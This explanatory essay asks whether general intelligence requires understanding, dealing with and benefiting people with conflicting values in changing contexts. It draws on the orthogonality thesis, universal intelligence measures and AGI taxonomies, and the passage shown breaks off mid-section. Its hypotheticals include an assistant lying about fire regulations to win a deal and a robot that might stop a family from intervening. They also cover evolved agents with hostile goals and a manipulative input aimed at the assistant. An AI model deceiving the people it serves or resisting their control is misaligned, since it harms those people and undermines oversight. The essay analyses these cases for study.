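# Whether general intelligence requires navigating human pluralism and changing contexts

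## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that can learn and perform well across a very wide range of tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or reads X-rays. Researchers have never agreed on one definition. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and could take over in nearly any operation that needs human intelligence. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks.

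These definitions include little about other people, yet people hold conflicting values, and what counts as acceptable behaviour varies with place, role and time. The question is whether a system that cannot cope with this is generally intelligent, and whether one that copes very well but at people's expense is. Some would say no in both cases. Others would treat at least the second failure as a separate problem, which the field calls alignment.

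### One hall, three groups

Suppose a town council asks an AI assistant to manage bookings for the town's shared hall. Three groups ask for the same Friday evening. The choir wants a last rehearsal before a concert, the prayer group wants quiet, and the youth club wants music and games for teenagers who have few other places to go. Some in the prayer group also think loud music has no place in the building, and the youth club's leaders think the older groups have had first pick for years.

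Then a coach accident kills several people from the town, and the council declares two weeks of mourning. The booking rules stay the same, but a games night that nobody minded a week earlier would now offend many people. The prayer group expects far more visitors than usual. The choir could turn its rehearsal into a memorial, if the families want one.

The assistant can do well or badly in three respects, and arguments about AGI often shift from one to another. The first is whether it can predict what each group wants, explain why, and see how the mourning changes what they want. The *understanding claim* is that a general intelligence must be able to do this for different people in different contexts.

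The *skill claim* is that a general intelligence must also be able to act successfully among such people. For the assistant, success might be an arrangement that all three groups accept and keep to, such as prayer from six to seven, the choir until nine, and the youth club on the first two Fridays after the mourning. Understanding does not guarantee this, since an assistant could describe every grievance correctly and then announce the split so curtly that the youth club walks out. Understanding and skill together can be called *social navigation*.

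Now suppose the assistant gets the same arrangement accepted by falsely telling the youth club that fire regulations forbid dancing. It has shown understanding, since the lie works only because the assistant guessed which excuse the club's leaders would not check, and skill, since everybody agreed. But it has not served the club. According to the *alignment claim*, a general intelligence must in fact act for people's benefit and keep doing so when the context changes.

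The claims are partly connected. An assistant that does not understand mourning will struggle to help anyone who is mourning, however good its intentions, so helping people reliably requires a good deal of understanding. It is much less clear whether understanding people leads an assistant to help them at all, and most of the dispute is about that.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

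The understanding and skill claims concern capability, while the alignment claim concerns conduct. A capability is something a system can do when someone directs it to. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The paper also separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it). *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes a propensity as what a system tends to do.

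A system's abilities can differ from its tendencies even in ordinary cases. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about gender or age. It can find the best allocations when gender and age play no part, but its bias makes other allocations unfair or inefficient. The same could happen with the hall. If the youth club loses out every time, we can't tell from the bookings alone whether the assistant is unable to work out a fair division or tends not to choose one.

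Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also give the distinction a mathematical form. In a standard model from the theory of testing, the probability that a system succeeds at a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The symbol θ stands for the system's ability, b for the difficulty of the task, and a for how sharply success depends on the gap between them. When ability equals difficulty the chance of success is one half, and more ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

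P = A · σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of a tendency, L and U are the lower and upper limits of the task's suitable range, and A scales the curve so that its peak is 1. Success is likely only when the tendency is between the limits. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the tendency can never be too strong, and the formula reduces to the one for capability.

Deference to custom would plausibly follow the second curve. If the assistant defers too little, it books a dance during the week of the funerals, and if it defers too much, it cancels everything, including the evening when teenagers who lost a friend hoped to see one another.

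In tests on six families of language models, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted behaviour better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone. They tested four propensities: preference for red or blue, attitude to risk, sociability, and readiness to make claims about things one does not know. They also name value alignment and norm compliance as propensities but did not measure them in these tests, and a tendency to treat a youth club fairly is presumably harder to measure than a colour preference.

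Alignment means that a system acts in accordance with human intentions and values, not merely that it knows them. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats alignment as a propensity, and adds that the intentions and values may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that existing definitions are not all compatible, and that much current research uses a minimal one, that the system behaves as intended. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) identifies an even weaker definition, under which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. That definition makes the alignment claim nearly trivial, because a system that can do almost any task reliably already comes close to meeting it, so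 the claim worth arguing about is the one concerning benefit to people.

Benefit is also a more demanding target than obedience. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) takes from the philosopher Iason Gabriel a list of five things a system could be aligned with: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. In the town, these could all differ. The council might instruct the assistant to keep the hall full when it intends to keep the peace. Each group prefers Friday, but a regular evening may be more in the youth club's interest. The values at stake include worship, music and care for the young. An assistant could follow the instruction perfectly and still serve the other four badly.

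### Values and norms

"Value pluralism" can mean the fact that people hold different values, as the three groups do, or the philosophical thesis that there are several real values that cannot be reduced to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) contrasts the thesis with monism, the view that there is only one ultimate value. Monism still allows many things to be valuable in everyday choices, provided that one more basic value explains their worth. A monist might hold, for example, that prayer, song and play matter only because each adds to human well-being.

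The fact does not establish the thesis, since the three groups might disagree simply because some of them are mistaken about what makes a town's life go well. The thesis also doesn't depend on disagreement. One woman who sings in the choir and prays with the prayer group could find that the two evenings offer her different goods that no common scale measures. The philosophers Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams pointed to something similar when they argued that a person can rationally regret what she gave up even after choosing correctly. If she had merely chosen more of the same good over less, it is hard to see what she would regret. The thesis also differs from relativism, since a pluralist about value doesn't have to think that every system of values is equally true.

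Values are what people care about, while norms are standards of behaviour that a community upholds by approval and disapproval. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that societies hold together through norms that help people resolve conflict and cooperate, and that this doesn't require deep shared values. For example, a choir and a prayer group can respect each other's room bookings without agreeing about the point of singing.

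Norms vary with the situation and change over time. Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023), in *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*, asked Americans how appropriate they found 37 everyday behaviours in a range of common situations, and compared the present with fifty years ago. A wider survey, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, also found that societies rank behaviours in particular situations in a broadly similar order, so they have a good deal in common despite their differences. A system that had learned these common norms could behave appropriately in many situations in an unfamiliar town, though perhaps not when people there are in mourning.

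### Two kinds of context shift

A change of context can change which norms apply, as the mourning does. The assistant may have learned about thousands of funerals in training, so that nothing in the situation is unfamiliar, but the right booking on Friday still differs from the right booking a week earlier. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) addresses this kind of shift when it describes human values as plural and dynamic and calls for AI systems to adapt as those values change.

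A change of context can also mean that the system meets conditions unlike those of its training. Suppose the council connects the assistant to the hall's door locks and bank account, which it has never controlled before, or a teenager pastes in a message worded to make it release the hall. The town's norms have not changed in either case. Here the council wants robustness, which the *2026 Singapore Consensus* describes as continuing to behave as intended under a broad range of circumstances, including unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to make the system fail.

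The difference affects what counts as a failure. In the mourning case, an assistant fails if it behaves exactly as it did before, while in the door lock case it only has to keep behaving as decently as it did before. Some events combine the two, such as a mourning custom that the assistant never encountered in training. To behave well then, it has to notice that the standard has changed and stay reliable in a situation outside its experience.

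### Four senses of "requires"

People who say that AGI requires social navigation can mean at least four things.

People who say that general intelligence requires social navigation may mean that social navigation is part of the definition, just as the pole vault is part of the decathlon because it is one of the ten events. A system without this ability would then not be generally intelligent, whatever else it could do.

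People who say that general intelligence requires navigating pluralism may mean that a system needs this ability to achieve its goals. An AGI that runs companies or builds power stations will depend on customers, officials and neighbours, and it will achieve little if it cannot deal with them. This is an empirical claim, and a way of reaching the same goals without anyone's cooperation would count against it, even if a booking assistant could not use that method.

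People who say general intelligence requires social ability may instead mean that the same learning produces both. A language model trained to predict an enormous body of human writing learns from chemistry texts and condolence letters together, so progress in one area could bring progress in the other. Social ability would then be a reliable sign of general intelligence without being part of it, and a different training method might produce one without the other.

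Lastly, they may mean that a system should have this ability before anyone deploys it. The council can refuse to install an assistant until its makers show that it treats the groups fairly. This is a demand on the people who build and use AI, and it implies nothing about what intelligence is. Someone who thinks intelligence and goodness are unconnected still has good reason to make it.

The claim that general intelligence requires social navigation can therefore be true in one sense and false in another. Imagine a system that outperforms people at software, accounting, drug design and most other valuable work, but schedules the games night in the week of the funerals because it cannot tell why anyone would mind. It could still be an AGI by the standard in OpenAI's charter, in which case that standard doesn't require social navigation. Whether it meets the standard in the *International AI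 Safety Report* depends on how many exceptions the phrase "almost all cognitive tasks" allows. Its existence would also show that learning can produce competence at most valuable work without social navigation, though the council would still have no obligation to install it.

Each of the four senses applies separately to the understanding, skill and alignment claims, which gives twelve possible theses. Someone can consistently hold that understanding people is part of the definition of AGI, that skill in dealing with them is a means to most of what an AGI would do, and that acting for their benefit is a condition of deploying it.

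### Where the views part

One view is that intelligence and values are separate. The best-known version is the orthogonality thesis, which says that, with some caveats, any level of intelligence could go with any final goal. A related view includes social ability in intelligence but excludes good values. In their taxonomy, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind list social cognition as one of ten faculties, but treat alignment with human values as a propensity rather than a faculty.

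Others hold that living with other people's values is part of being intelligent. On this view, the lie about the fire regulations may show a flaw in intelligence as well as in conduct.

The remaining view is that any definition of intelligence involves a choice of values. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) contrasts realists, who take intelligence to be one universal capacity, with pluralists, who think it varies by domain and context. A person can accept pluralism about intelligence without accepting pluralism about values, and vice versa. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further, telling Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural."

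These views differ on three points. The first is how much AI systems now grasp of differing norms and values, which bears on whether that grasp comes with general ability. The second is whether conflicts of value have answers that intelligence could find, or whether part of the dispute over the hall would stay open even after the three groups voted. The third is whether good conduct survives a change of context as ability grows, for example whether an assistant that was fair in an ordinary week stays fair during the mourning, and whether a far more capable successor would.

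## The view that intelligence and values are separate

The hall assistant needed foresight and planning to lie about fire regulations, and an honest assistant would need the same abilities to find a timetable that everybody could accept. Some researchers generalize from cases like this and treat intelligence as skill at finding means to ends, whatever the ends are. On this view, alignment is not part of general intelligence, and skill with people is one useful ability among many.

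### Any goal, any level of intelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave this view its best-known form in *The Superintelligent Will*. He pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Each point on the graph stands for a possible agent, and according to the orthogonality thesis, an agent could exist at more or less every point. For example, an extremely intelligent system might have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

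Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general." He argues that a search for good plans can serve any goal. A planner predicts what each available action would lead to, ranks the results by how well they serve its goal, and takes the highest-ranked action. In this outline, the goal affects only the ranking. If the council told the hall assistant to aim for the highest rent instead of fair access, the assistant would forecast who would turn up, who would complain and what each group would pay as accurately as before, but it would use those forecasts to run an auction.

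Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated motivations. A goal has to be connected to a system's decisions before it counts as that system's goal, and this may take some intelligence. A system that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is logically possible, so it doesn't imply that every combination is equally likely or equally easy to build. Bostrom thinks an AI with a goal like counting sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values. None of these caveats implies that a very intelligent system must care about people.

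David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, the assistant could come to believe that the youth club deserves a turn on Fridays and still have no inclination to give it one. This would answer the natural objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would work out what is good and want different things as a result. Hume's theory supports Bostrom's view, but Bostrom does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent could have another desire strong enough to override them. It could also be extremely intelligent without ever forming such beliefs, or be built so differently from humans that it has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires.

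Bostrom makes a similar allowance for moral facts. Even if such facts exist, and anyone who fully understands them feels moved to act on them, fully understanding them may take some faculty other than means-ends skill. An agent could be brilliant at planning without that faculty. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose great suffering next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man might still plan flawlessly, and by "intelligence" Bostrom means only skill at planning.

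A good deal therefore depends on how intelligence is defined. *Arguing orthogonality published form*, a defence of the thesis on the website LessWrong, suggests replacing "intelligence" with "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" because "intelligence" has too many connotations. If intelligence means only skill at achieving goals, its separation from values is nearly true by definition. Someone could still dispute it by arguing that an agent with a trivial or cruel goal cannot become highly skilled in this sense. But the argument gives no reason to reject a broader definition of intelligence that includes good judgement about what is worth doing.

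Bostrom uses the narrow meaning for a practical reason. He wants to know what different systems would do, and a system that fails a demanding philosophical standard of rationality can still be very powerful. This is a good reason for the council to care about a system's means-ends skill before giving it control, but a weaker reason to think that this skill is all people mean, or ought to mean, by general intelligence.

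### Intelligence as a sum of rewards

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned a similar idea into a formula. They began with definitions by psychologists and other researchers, about 70 according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and looked for what these had in common. They concluded that "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

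In their mathematical version, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and receives a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins it should always guess one, but if it notices that the coins are biased, it should change its guess. The agent's task is always to collect as much reward as it can, so whoever specifies the environment also specifies the goal.

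The intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The agent π is a rule that gives the probability of each next action, given everything that has happened so far. The formula contains nothing about how the agent works inside. μ is a single environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ.

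K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight is 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves an environment's contribution to the total. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to favour agents that prefer simple explanations. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that habitually expected answers like 58 would do badly in simple environments, which have most of the weight.

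Finally, Σ adds up the weighted rewards. An agent gets a high total only by doing well in many environments. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one.

A toy case with only two environments shows what the formula implies for social ability. One environment is a puzzle that the agent solves alone. Its shortest description is 2 bits long, so its weight is 2^(−2), or 0.25. In the other the agent bargains with the three groups over the hall. That description is 3 bits long and the weight is 0.125. (Real descriptions would be far longer.)

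| Agent | Reward in the puzzle | Reward in bargaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soloist | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.275 |
| Honest all-rounder | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.3 |
| Deceitful all-rounder | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.3 |

The soloist solves the puzzle perfectly but still comes last because it bargains badly. It would need a bargaining reward of 0.4 to tie. Social failure lowers the score as any other failure does, by an amount that depends on the task's weight. If the bargaining task took 10 bits to describe, its weight would fall to about 0.001 and the soloist would win by roughly 0.250 to 0.201. Describing real people takes a far longer program than describing a puzzle, so any one environment that contains them has a tiny weight, although there are a great many such environments.

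The honest and the deceitful all-rounder have identical totals because V counts only how much reward an agent collects. A programmer could write an environment in which lying lowers the reward, and another, with a program hardly any longer, in which lying raises it. An agent incapable of honesty would lose points in the first environment. An agent with a very high total could probably either lie or be honest, depending on which earned more reward. The formula therefore measures capability but not what the agent would tend to do if nobody set its goal.

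Because of that omission, the formula fits Bostrom's thesis only imperfectly. A superb planner that cared only about counting sand and ignored every reward would get a low total. So would an agent that insisted on treating the youth club fairly when the reward was for something else. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a more accurate framework would separate the goal system from both the agent and the environment. They put the goal inside the environment because that was simpler and enough for their purposes.

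They treat intelligence as the effect of abilities such as reasoning and planning, not as any particular set of abilities, so understanding people is not a constituent of it. When they discuss the psychologist Anne Anastasi's definition, which refers to the abilities a person needs to survive and advance in a particular culture, they remark that culture is part of the agent's environment. An agent that could predict how a town reacts to a fatal accident would collect more reward in environments that contain towns. Its grasp of mourning would help cause its high score, as a good memory would, but would not be part of the definition of intelligence.

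Nobody can compute K exactly, which is a serious practical defect in the formula. Legg and Hutter offer a definition rather than a test, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* describes the measure as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. So no one can calculate how many points an actual AI system loses by dealing badly with people.

They also leave out how an agent achieves its results. A machine that looked up every answer in an impossibly large table would count as highly intelligent if it did well across enough environments. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced the ARC puzzle tests, the AI researcher François Chollet instead defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience, and how far the new tasks differ from the old. By this standard, an assistant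 that learned the town's customs from three council meetings would be more intelligent than one that needed three million transcripts to become equally skilled. Chollet's definition covers social learning when the tasks include social ones, but it also leaves out motives, so a system could count as intelligent for efficiently learning which lies a youth club will believe.

### A score based on human abilities

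One might expect a definition of AGI that takes human beings as its standard to give more weight to social life. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of ability tests using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests whose scores tend to rise and fall together.

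The list has ten domains, and each contributes 10% to a total "AGI score":

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as an AGI only if it scores 100%. They weight the domains equally to prioritize breadth, so excelling at mathematics cannot make up for having no memory.

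None of the ten domains is for social skill or values. Theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others and see how they differ from one's own, is one of five narrow abilities under on-the-spot reasoning, alongside deduction, induction, planning and adaptation. A system with no theory of mind would therefore lose fewer than ten points. Other domains include parts of social understanding. General knowledge includes culture and social science, and long-term memory storage includes the ability to link a person's rules and preferences to the right context and apply them later without a reminder. An assistant would need that ability to remember that the prayer group likes quiet. Nothing in the list covers getting three groups to accept a timetable, or wanting the timetable to be fair.

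This definition requires the full 100% for AGI, so theory of mind is strictly necessary, but so are a sense of rhythm and quick reactions. Theory of mind therefore has no special status among the components of general intelligence. A system could also reach 100% and still lie, for example about fire regulations.

Hendrycks and colleagues scored OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) at 27% and GPT-5 (2025) at 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. It got 7 points out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning, up from GPT-4's zero. The 57% score does not apply to later systems.

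The score fits the separation view but is weak evidence for it. Factor analysis can only group abilities that somebody has tested, so a missing social domain may reflect what psychologists chose to measure. The choice of domains is also disputable, since Google DeepMind's taxonomy lists social cognition separately. Leaving out values is easier to defend, because ability tests measure what people can do when they try, and dishonest people can try as hard as honest ones.

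### Can an intelligent agent question its goals?

The philosophers Vincent C. Müller and Michael Cannon object to how the orthogonality thesis is used in arguments that AI threatens human survival. The first premise of the standard argument is that AI may become so intelligent that people lose control of it. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so the system in control might have a terrible goal. Müller and Cannon think "intelligence" means different things in the two premises.

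People might well lose control of a system with general intelligence, the broad kind that humans have. But some critics of the orthogonality thesis argue that general intelligence includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing, and they doubt that such an agent could be content with just any goal. The thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal, but it's much less clear that a system with only this skill could escape human control. If the critics are right, no single notion of intelligence makes it true both that a system could escape human control and that it could have any goal.

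A defender can answer that instrumental intelligence may itself be general. Legg and Hutter's formula describes this kind of intelligence, since a high total requires success in a huge variety of environments but no reflection on whether the rewards are worth having. To outwit people, an agent needs to understand that they question their goals. The rent-maximising assistant needs to foresee that the choir's leader may regret a deal and try to cancel it, but that doesn't mean the assistant must have regrets of its own.

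Reflection would not necessarily change an agent's goals either. If the sand-counter asked itself whether counting sand is worthwhile, it would have to judge by some standard. If its only standard were how much sand gets counted, it would answer yes. Bostrom adds that an agent usually has a reason to protect its final goals, because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. He mentions exceptions, such as an agent that already wants to become more compassionate.

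This answer shows that the separation view can use one notion of intelligence throughout, but not how real systems would behave. People sometimes give up goals after thinking hard about them. Whether an artificial system would do the same depends on how it works, which we cannot learn from an argument about logical possibility. Even if it did, its new goals might not benefit people. Müller and Cannon's objection therefore weakens the argument about survival more than the view that alignment is a separate matter.

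### The argument from evolution

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, rejects the separation of intelligence and values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) defines values broadly, as systematic preferences. An animal that spits out a bitter berry has such a preference, which lets it avoid poison instead of being eliminated by natural selection. Evolution added pain, fear, attachment and curiosity, and humans also acquired beliefs and social norms. All of these direct attention. An animal in a forest mostly notices food, danger and shelter from the start, rather than building a neutral picture and then deciding what matters in it. Heylighen concludes that evolved intelligence is value-laden.

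He then argues that artificial intelligence cannot avoid this either. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, so 60 turns allow 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. An answer of 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could take any of 10^2000 forms. No computer can examine so many possibilities, so an intelligent system must ignore almost all of them. Heylighen calls this the frame problem and thinks only values can solve it, because they determine in advance what is relevant.

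According to Heylighen, language models learn what is relevant from human writing, which combines facts with values. If someone asks a model to design a factory that makes as many paperclips as possible, it will suggest good wire and fast machines. It won't suggest human bodies as raw material, even if the chemistry would work, because nothing people write makes that a plausible next step. He also thinks that an intelligent agent needs many conflicting values, so that each limits how far the agent takes the others and the agent can prioritize a different one when circumstances change. An agent with one overriding goal would be less adaptable and so, in his view, less intelligent.

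Defenders of the separation can accept that a search needs values to guide it without accepting that those values must be humane. A chess program avoids examining every sequence of moves by estimating how good a position is, and that estimate concerns only winning. A burglar's values direct his attention to unlocked windows, overflowing letterboxes and dogs because these matter for burglary. Heylighen's own account of evolution also supports this point, since he holds that natural selection promotes selfishness.

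His argument about language models also assumes that their training texts mostly express values that readers accept, but novels, histories and court reports describe fraud and murder in detail. He recommends training models to refuse requests for bomb instructions and blackmail notes. This training would be unnecessary if acquiring knowledge made models reliably avoid misusing it, and capable systems have misbehaved. The paperclip case, however, is a hypothetical illustration and provides no experimental evidence.

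Heylighen concedes that if people let AI agents copy themselves, and selection favoured the agents that spread best, the agents could evolve values that conflict with human ones. He thinks they could be much more dangerous than a computer virus because they would be intelligent. The orthogonality thesis also allows for high intelligence combined with values hostile to people. Heylighen and Bostrom therefore disagree more about what developers are likely to build than about what could exist.

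Heylighen has a reasonable case on that question. The systems in Bostrom's examples each have one simple goal, and a system that learns from human writing may well turn out more like a person with many half-consistent concerns. If knowledge and decent values usually come out of the same training, then progress in one would be a sign of progress in the other. But that link would depend on how the AI was built, and another method, or a further stage of training with a different aim, could produce one without the other.

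### Goals that depend on other people

Someone can accept the orthogonality thesis and still doubt that social ability is just one skill among many. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, accept the thesis but point out that it is "not a free orthogonality," because a goal limits which abilities can be used to pursue it. A system that finds a family's favourite moments among thousands of photographs needs computer vision, not computer algebra. By the same reasoning, an agent whose goal involves customers, officials or neighbours needs to be able to deal with them. Most goals that anyone is likely to give an AI involve other people, and even an AI that only counts the grains of sand on Boracay will need permission to close the beach.

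The separation view is consistent with all of this. Social skill would be a means to most goals, and an agent without it would fail at many tasks, as the soloist did in the toy case. How much this matters depends on the tasks. Designing a drug takes less bargaining than testing one on volunteers, and an agent with enough power of its own might need little cooperation. The objection is a good reason to expect a useful AGI to be skilled with people, but it does not show that social skill is different in kind from memory or planning, which are also means to almost every goal.

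A harder question for the separation view is whether living among people would push a clever agent towards good conduct. Bostrom describes one way it could. An agent with no initial interest in honesty may miss out on profitable deals if others don't trust it to keep its promises. It would then have a reason to adopt promise-keeping as a final goal, and to let others check that it had done so.

This works only when others can check and have something to offer. The choir pays rent and could move to the church, so a rent-maximising assistant has a reason to keep its word to the choir. The teenagers pay nothing and have few other places to go, so the assistant gains little by being honest with them. Yet people in their position most need it to care about them for their own sake.

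Sarma and Hay give an example that separates the three claims. A household robot whose job is to prepare meals works out, correctly, that the family's pet is nutritious, fails to recognise what the animal means to the family, and cooks it. If the robot could not have known that the family loved the pet, it lacked understanding. A more intelligent robot would not make this mistake, and one that made many like it would be a poor candidate for general intelligence. To that extent the understanding claim holds, either because understanding others is one of the listed abilities, as in the AGI score, or because good results among people depend on it, as in Legg and Hutter's measure. The skill claim holds as a claim about means, and is stronger the more the robot's work involves people.

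Suppose the robot knew exactly how the family felt about the pet but cooked it anyway, because its only goal was nutrition. More intelligence would not help, and might only make the robot better at preventing the family from stopping it. The alignment claim therefore fails as an account of what intelligence is, at least if intelligence means skill at reaching goals, though alignment is still a good requirement for allowing a robot into a home.

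## The view that social ability is part of intelligence but good values are not

According to the separation view, the household robot that cooks the family's pet out of ignorance lacks a useful skill. Other researchers go further and say it lacks part of intelligence itself, as it would if it could not remember or plan. They agree, however, that a robot that knowingly cooks the pet may be fully intelligent, and that its values are at fault.

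### Social cognition as one of ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the most detailed version of this middle view. Eight of the ten faculties in their taxonomy are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning and holding back impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several building blocks. For example, dealing well with the prayer group requires remembering what it has asked for and reasoning about what will disturb it.

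The parts of social cognition are as follows, with examples from the hall.

| Part | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Social perception | Reading faces, tone of voice and body language | Hearing that the choir's leader has agreed only reluctantly |
| Theory of mind | Reasoning about beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions | Realising that the youth club expects to lose again |
| Social skills: norms | Recognising norms and acting according to them | Postponing the games night after the accident |
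| Social skills: cooperation | Working with others towards common goals | Planning a memorial with the families |
| Social skills: negotiation | Working with others whose goals conflict | Dividing up Friday evening |
| Social skills: deception | Misleading others in order to achieve goals | Inventing a fire regulation |
| Social skills: persuasion | Influencing attitudes, beliefs or behaviour | Convincing the choir to finish by nine |

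Knowledge about societies and cultures is not in the table because Burnell and colleagues put it under memory. An assistant could know the funeral customs of a hundred countries and still have poor social cognition if it did not notice when someone writing to it was grieving.

They also say that a system which lags behind people in any of the ten faculties cannot match the generality of human intelligence. If human generality is the standard for AGI, then understanding and dealing with people are part of general intelligence, not just means to other goals. Elsewhere, however, they call the list a hypothesis and a starting point, and they concede that researchers still have to show how a weakness in each faculty affects performance in real tasks.

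### Why deception is on the list

Burnell and colleagues include deception, which would not appear on a list of virtues, among the abilities they expect of a generally intelligent system. They add only that deception and persuasion could count as harmful capabilities in some contexts. By this standard, the assistant's lie about fire regulations is evidence of its social cognition.

One reason to include deception in the taxonomy is that the same ability helps an assistant recognize lies. An assistant that could not imagine a lie would give the keys to any caller who claimed to be from the choir. Including deception also keeps the taxonomy consistent. If Burnell and colleagues had included only the social skills that people approve of, they would have made good values part of intelligence without arguing for it.

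But it makes test scores harder to interpret. Suppose an examiner tells the assistant to bluff in a negotiation and it refuses. It scores zero for deception, as would a system too simple to bluff. Burnell and colleagues consider a full account of propensities, including alignment, critical for deployment decisions, but they leave it outside the paper's scope. A system could therefore outscore 99% of people on all ten faculties, and its buyers would still not know whether it lies without being asked to.

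### Testing a system against people

In the proposed evaluation, researchers first give the AI system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and independent auditors should check them. Researchers then give people the same tasks under the same conditions, including the same instructions and tools. Finally, they calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty, which gives a profile of its strengths and weaknesses. According to the proposal, a system that beats the median person on nine faculties but falls below the median on social cognition would probably struggle in at least some real situations.

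Few suitable tasks exist for testing social cognition. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and they want tests in several formats because a system may do well on one format for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. The usual formats are narrow. *ZenGen* (2026) evaluates a language model on five collections of questions about social understanding, and four of them, with 19,412 questions in total, are entirely multiple choice. Choosing the best of four descriptions of a quarrel tests little of the ability needed to settle one. Research on systems that also use sight or sound has a similar bias. *The Social Gaze of LLMs* (Liu, Rabbani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 176 publications on such systems and found that all of them dealt with social perception and 95% with social reasoning, but only about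 42% with interaction.

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a contest on Kaggle, a data science competition site, to help fill the gaps. It offered $200,000 for new tests in five areas, including social cognition. Entrants competed to design tests, so a prize is little evidence of how well AI systems understand people. Two of the winning entries tested other faculties. According to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on a commercial site, one grand prize went to a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The prize for executive functions went to a set of simple strategy games, which the blogger zxsimon, one of the designers, describes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. Only five people tried the games for comparison, far short of the broad human sample the framework calls for.

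### Whose answer is correct?

Some questions about other people have a right answer that doesn't depend on how most people would respond. If a choir leader leaves the keys in a drawer and someone moves them while she is out, she will look for them in the drawer. Asking a sample of people where she will look shows only how many get it right. With a question about norms, researchers may also have to use the sample's responses to decide what the right answer is.

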